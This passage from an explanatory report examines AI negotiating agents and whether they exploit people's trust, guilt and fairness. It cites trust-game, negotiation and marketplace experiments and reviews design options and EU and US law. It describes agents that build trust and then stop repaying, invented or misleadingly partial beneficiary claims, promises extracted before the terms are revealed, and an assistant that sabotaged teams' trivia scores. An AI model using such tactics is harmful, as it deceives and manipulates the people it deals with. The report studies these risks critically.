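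A selfish investor who expected a selfish trustee would send nothing and end with 200 units, leaving the trustee with none. The agent, as trustee, therefore earns something only if people don't behave as the selfish prediction says. If a person sent everything and the agent always returned half, each would end up with 300.

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when the trustee's repayments were random. People generally sent more after receiving a larger share back. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict each investment from the history of the game. They then trained two versions of the agent by trial and error, with the network standing in for people. One version learned to earn as much as possible, and the other to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible.

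Finally, each version played with new people. The agent trained for gain played with 209. It began with large repayments, which built trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned an average of 273 units, according to *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data. This was more than the investors earned, and significantly more than the trustee earned when repayments were random or chosen by the agent trained for equality.

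The agent trained for equality played with 155 people. When someone sent 10 units, it typically returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each side with about 20 units for the round. It also made large repayments early to encourage people who had sent very little. People increased their investments over the game, and the gap between the two sides' earnings was significantly smaller than with either the random trustee or the agent trained for gain.

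Both agents learned from the same model of people, so what they did to people depended on the goal the researchers gave them. This weakens the argument that a better model must leave people worse off. The experiment also shows how little data an agent needs to exploit people. The neural network was trained only on random repayments, never on those of an agent trying to win someone's trust, yet its predictions were good enough to train such an agent. Ordinary records of how customers respond to good and bad treatment could also be enough.

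The experiment is limited evidence of exploitation. It had no second group of investors who were told what the agent was trained to do, so it is unclear how many would have stopped investing if they had known. A selfish person in the trustee's position would also return nothing in the last round, and might first build trust in the same way. The experiment compared the agent with random repayments rather than with a skilled human trustee, so it doesn't show that the agent was better than people at exploiting investors.

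Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with language models as the investors and trained new agents against each model. The agent trained for gain earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, more than it had earned from people. It earned only 205 from Gemini 1.5, which earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they also finished ahead of the agent. But when they faced an agent trained for equality, their caution left both sides with less than they could have earned. People did well with that agent because they were willing to trust it. These models are several generations old, but any investor who never trusts will avoid exploitation and also miss the gains from a fair partner.

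Trust can also make people vulnerable in a joint task. In an experiment in *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant learned to predict how its teammates' trust in it changed, and used those predictions to make teams of three people do worse at trivia questions.

Widespread exploitation could make people less fair as well as leave them worse off. In the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, people proposed fair trades although nothing rewarded them for fairness, perhaps because they expected others to value it too. Qian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that repeated dealings with agents that take as much as they can might undermine norms of fairness and make negotiations more hostile. If they are right, an agent that learned from today's people would predict people less accurately as agents like it spread, and people would lose some of the gains they now make by trusting one another.

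### Asking a favour

In the 2004 Colored Trails test, the agent predicted that better-off people might be willing to help and asked them for favours that a responder with a high β would want to grant. This looks more like accommodation than exploitation, because such a responder got an outcome they preferred.

But the responders thought they were helping a person. In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, people who were ahead put almost no weight on a machine's earnings when no person would receive them. Some responders might have refused if they had known they were giving up points for a program. In that case, the problem would be their false belief about who was asking, not the prediction that people can be generous.

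Asking only people who rarely refuse is harder to judge. Suppose many firms' agents use the same records to find generous customers, and each asks for a small favour, such as accepting a late delivery without a refund. A customer might happily grant any one request but object on learning that they receive ten times as many as other people. An experiment would miss this objection if it explained only a single request and didn't tell people how often agents ask them and why.

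### Naming a person who benefits

People in the same study gave up more for a machine when its earnings went to a person than when they didn't know who received the money. An agent that earns money for a person can therefore make people more generous by truthfully saying so. Under the test for exploitation, this clearly isn't exploitative, because the information helps people understand the deal better.

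An agent that invents a beneficiary gets money that people would have kept if they had known the truth. Its records may look the same as those of an honest agent, because a false claim works as well as a true one while people believe it. A principal that judges the agent only by its earnings could reward the lie without noticing.

True statements can mislead too. Suppose a firm pays 1% of its agent's earnings to a warehouse worker and keeps the rest, and the agent mentions only the worker. Customers who believe that most of the money goes to the worker may give more than they would if they knew the split. An agent could also mention the worker only to customers it predicts will be generous. To find out whether that is exploitation, researchers would have to tell customers how the money is split and how the agent chooses whom to tell about the worker, then see whether they still agreed.

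### Asking for a promise

A promise often helps both sides. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, for example, both players may end up better off if the investor asks the trustee for a promise and then invests. A trustee who knew that the investor asked because people tend to keep their word would have little reason to object.

The case changes if the agent obtains the promise before the person knows what keeping it will require. Vanberg found that people keep promises partly because they made them, regardless of what the other person expects. A contractor who promises to finish a job "whatever it takes" may feel bound to work an unpaid weekend after the agent reveals how large the job is. The agent would have used the contractor's reluctance to break a promise to get terms the contractor would have refused at the start. If the agent had described the whole job before asking for the promise,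 the contractor could have refused or asked for more money.

An agent can also exaggerate how much its principal is counting on someone, so that a person with a high θ gives up more to avoid the guilt of disappointing the principal. If the principal expected nothing, all of that guilt comes from a false belief that the agent created. The tactic may fail with people who give less when others expect more. Stringhi's results suggest that it may also fail when the principal would end up far ahead of the person giving.

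When two people exchange promises, each may keep their word partly because they would feel guilty about breaking it. An AI agent may feel no such guilt. If it keeps promises only when doing so benefits it, the other person may still feel bound by their promise even though the agent does not. Someone who assumes the agent feels the same obligation could agree to do their part first, on terms they would refuse if they knew when the agent planned to break its word.

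## What could limit exploitation

People can protect themselves from an exploitative agent by refusing its offers, taking their business elsewhere or warning others, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

### Refusal and reputation

Suppose a shop's agent earns $4 from each fair deal with a regular customer and could earn $6 by exploiting them. The customer will come back for ten more deals unless they notice the exploitation after the first one and leave. Eleven fair deals earn $44. Exploiting the customer every time earns $66 if they don't notice and $6 if they do. If p is the chance that they notice, exploitation earns 66 − 60p dollars on average, which is more than $44 when p is below about 37%.

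That chance may be small. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its language model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one run, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and in another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

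People didn't seem to notice that Opus agents got better deals than Haiku agents. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The Opus agents were just better at trading, so this is evidence about whether people notice a bad deal, not about whether agents exploit someone's fairness. But Anthropic could see the gap only because it had run the same market several times, while an ordinary customer sees one price.

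Comparing prices with other customers would help, but less if every offer is personalized, because a different price could then have an innocent reason. Lies are easier to catch, at least in repeated dealings like those Yoshioka and Fujita studied.

People could also send an agent of their own, which may be harder to sway with guilt. But it would need to be about as good as the one it faces. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when it sold to Opus, though the items were not all the same. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School warns in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources.

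### Tough agents and the willingness to deceive

People who meet a hard bargainer may also start to bargain harder. In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Mell, Lucas and Gratch told participants in the United States to imagine they had bought software that would negotiate with other people for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a computer agent and rated the tactics again.

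Some participants met a tough agent, which opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly. Others met a fair one, which proposed balanced splits. Each kind came in a polite and a rude version, and none lied or hid what it wanted.

| Tactic | Before tough agent | After tough agent | Before fair agent | After fair agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting facts or goals | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
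| Using anger or disappointment to win concessions | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| All deceptive tactics, including withholding information | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

In all three rows, the change after a tough agent differed significantly from the change after a fair one. Rudeness made no difference. The number of points people had lost did not explain the result either, so people were probably not just taking revenge for a bad score.

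*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, with 190 people. For all deceptive tactics together, the fall after fair agents was statistically significant, but the rise after tough ones could be due to chance. The two groups also differed before they negotiated, and the difference between their final averages, 4.32 and 3.99, could be due to chance. So the evidence that fair agents made people more honest is at least as good as the evidence that tough agents made them less honest.

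The 2020 paper also includes two surveys. Among 741 people in the first, those who imagined programming an agent approved of deception more than those who imagined negotiating for themselves (4.17 compared with 3.86). The difference was similar but not significant in the second survey, of 173 people. Among people with equal amounts of negotiating experience, those with worse experiences approved of deception more. Earlier work by de Melo and colleagues found that people treat others more fairly when they act through an agent. Both results could be true if delegation makes people more generous in their offers but more willing to let software mislead someone.

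The tough agents averaged 36.6 points and the fair ones 32.0. People averaged 24.7 points against the tough agents and 30.0 against the fair ones. The combined total was almost the same, so the tough agents gained mostly by taking points from people. If facing a tough agent also makes people more willing to deceive, the harm falls on the next person they deal with, and the tough agent's principal has no reason to take it into account.

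### Could fairness norms wear down?

Qian and colleagues suggested that agents that take all they can might undermine norms of fairness. That would happen only if people lowered their own standards after being treated badly, applied the lower standards to other people as well as machines, and kept them over time. Mell and colleagues provide some evidence for the first two steps, since their participants were choosing tactics to use on other people. But the participants only stated which tactics they would authorise, minutes after a single negotiation. They had no chance to actually lie, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

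There are also reasons to doubt the conjecture. People feel less guilt towards machines, so they may keep a separate standard for them and go on treating one another as before. People also can't learn that unfairness is normal from exploitation they don't notice. They rarely detect the false claims about preferences described earlier, so those claims could do less damage to norms than an agent that openly demands nearly everything, even if people lose a lot to them.

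A proper test would have people deal with extractive or fair agents for several weeks and then play ultimatum and trust games with one another. Until someone runs one, the erosion of norms is a plausible risk with little direct evidence. People approved less of deception after dealing with fair agents, which suggests that agents could also strengthen norms.

### What an agent owes each side

One side of the dispute over duties holds that an agent owes its principal the best lawful terms it can get. A person who hires a negotiator expects the negotiator to take their side, and the counterpart is free to refuse. An agent that offers $4 when $3 would do gives away a dollar of its principal's money. Human professions have similar duties. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers point out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client.

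The other side holds that AI agents can do things no human negotiator can, and that this creates duties to the counterpart. A salesperson who learns that apologetic customers accept late deliveries can use this on a few hundred people, but a firm's agent can use it on millions. People tolerate some bluffing because both sides are guessing, and a person's agreement means less when only one side can guess well. Undemanding people are also protected when an agent can't tell them apart from people who would refuse a bad offer, and personalized offers remove that protection.

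Scale alone is a weak argument for limiting agents. Supermarkets use sales records to set prices for millions of people, and few customers think this wrongs them. More accurate predictions can even help the counterpart, because fewer deals fail. Personalisation is harder to defend, especially when an agent offers someone less because it predicts that they would feel guilty about saying no. Comparing agents with human professionals doesn't settle the matter in the principal's favour, since lawyers negotiating for a client still aren't allowed to lie to the other side about facts.

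Anthropic takes a position between the two in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training its models. The company asks Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people it deals with but does not act for, for example by "being honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing their interests. This rules out false claims about what the principal wants, but it does not oblige Claude to seek an equal split. The passage also leaves open whether a considerate negotiator may estimate the lowest price a particular person would take.

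Anthropic seems to be working on such questions. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had consulted law firms about how lawyers push a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. A signed document would clarify what the agent owes its user, but the other party doesn't sign it and may never see it.

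The dispute matters less if considerate agents do nearly as well for their principals as ruthless ones. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. Colliander reports that Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing Haiku with Opus improved results six times as much. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no significant difference. But in both projects agents bargained with other agents. When Mell and colleagues tested agents against people, the tough agents earned 14% more than the fair ones, so a principal may well get less by using a considerate agent.

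### What each design rule would change

A designer could make the agent care about the counterpart's payoff. Let k be the value the agent puts on a dollar for the counterpart, compared with a dollar for its principal. In the $10 division with no fallback, it would choose the offer x that maximises

P(x) × (10 − x + k × x)

The table applies this to Fehr and Schmidt's four types.

| Design | Offer | Principal's average | Counterpart's average |
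|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each person's threshold, k = 0 | Each person's threshold | $7.81 | $2.19 |
| Knows each person's threshold, k = 0.5 | Each person's threshold | $7.81 | $2.19 |
| No personal estimates, k = 0 | $3.33 to everyone | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| No personal estimates, k = 0.5 | $4.44 to everyone | $5.56 | $4.44 |
| Always splits evenly | $5 to everyone | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The weight k makes no difference in the second row. As long as k is below 1, the agent values a dollar for the counterpart less than a dollar for the principal, so it raises an offer only to avoid a refusal. If it already knows the least each person will accept, it can offer exactly that and has no reason to offer more. When it has to make everyone the same offer, a k above about 0.31 raises that offer from $3.33 to $4.44. A designer who wants better terms for people whose thresholds the agent knows needs a different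 objective, such as a minimum offer or a penalty for unequal payoffs.

Giving weight to the other person's payoff does not by itself make an agent honest either. In the fruit example, lying gives the woman $30 and the man $15, while honesty gives them $20 each. An agent acting for her that multiplies his payoff by k would prefer the lie for any k below 2, because 30 + 15k is then more than 20 + 20k.

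A ban on false statements deals with that case. Gratch and colleagues found that people accepted the offer 88% of the time after the lie and 58% after the truth, so an offer worth $30 to the proposer earns an average of $26.40 with the lie and $17.40 without it. A proposer who can't lie would do better to offer the equal deal, worth $20, if people accept it at least 87% of the time. The ban would then cost the principal an average of at least $6.40. It would not stop an agent from winning someone's trust through its actions and then ceasing to return their money.

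Forbidding an agent to estimate each person's threshold would cost the principal $1.81 per $10 if the agent could otherwise know every threshold exactly. With the imperfect guesses described earlier, it would cost about $0.30, and people would gain about $0.70. Short conversations may reveal too little for even that accuracy. Anthropic found in Project Swap that, after a five-minute chat about reading tastes, agents ranked pairs of books as their own principal did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

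An instruction not to estimate thresholds may be hard to enforce, because a language model could still react to hints in what a person writes. It would be safer to let a separate program set the price, using records of similar sales but not the seller's messages.

An agent could disclose that it is an AI, but people tend to offer disclosed AIs less. If it disclosed that an offer was personalized, people would know to be careful, but not how much more they could get. Explaining what the agent predicted and what else it could have offered would do the most to prevent exploitation as defined here, because people could refuse terms they objected to. This disclosure would also disadvantage the principal the most, and it would reveal the principal's limits to a counterpart who keeps their own secret.

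Outside auditors can find patterns that no single customer could see. They could send the agent hundreds of test sellers with the same bicycle and the same minimum price, some apologetic and some blunt, and compare its offers. An audit changes offers only if someone acts on the results. The principal would have to pay for it and let outsiders examine its methods. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest certifying agents and testing whether an agent has understood its client. Those checks would mainly protect the principal, so an auditor would also need to test how the agent treats counterparts.

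### The law in December 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It has also banned distorting people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

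Ordinary fairness is not a vulnerability under this text, because a dislike of unequal payoffs, a tendency to feel guilt and a habit of keeping promises don't come from a person's age, disability or economic situation. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but that loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The Act might therefore protect sellers who are desperate for rent money without protecting sellers just because they are kind.

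The Act's ban on manipulation doesn't require the victim to be vulnerable, so it could cover an agent that invents a needy beneficiary. The ban is similar to this report's test for exploitation, but it also requires significant harm. Losing a few dollars on a bicycle would hardly qualify, although harm can build up over time, according to the Act's preamble.

EU consumer law sets a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids firms to mislead or unduly pressure consumers in ways likely to change their decisions, even if the harm is small. It gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or "credulity", which is closer to the trust an agent might exploit. A separate rule requires firms to tell online customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Neither rule would cover a bicycle sale between two private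 people.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A false story about who gets the money could easily be deceptive. A truthful low offer is harder to call unfair, because the customer can refuse it. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many firms to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

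Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. The United States has no general federal rule like this, but some states have narrower ones. California, for example, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale.

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don’t exist yet". This is fair if it means rules written for such agents, but existing rules on deception still apply to a firm whose software lies. The larger gap is that an honest agent could probably offer each person the least it expects them to accept without breaking any of these rules, as long as it says it is an AI and gives any required notice of a personalised price.
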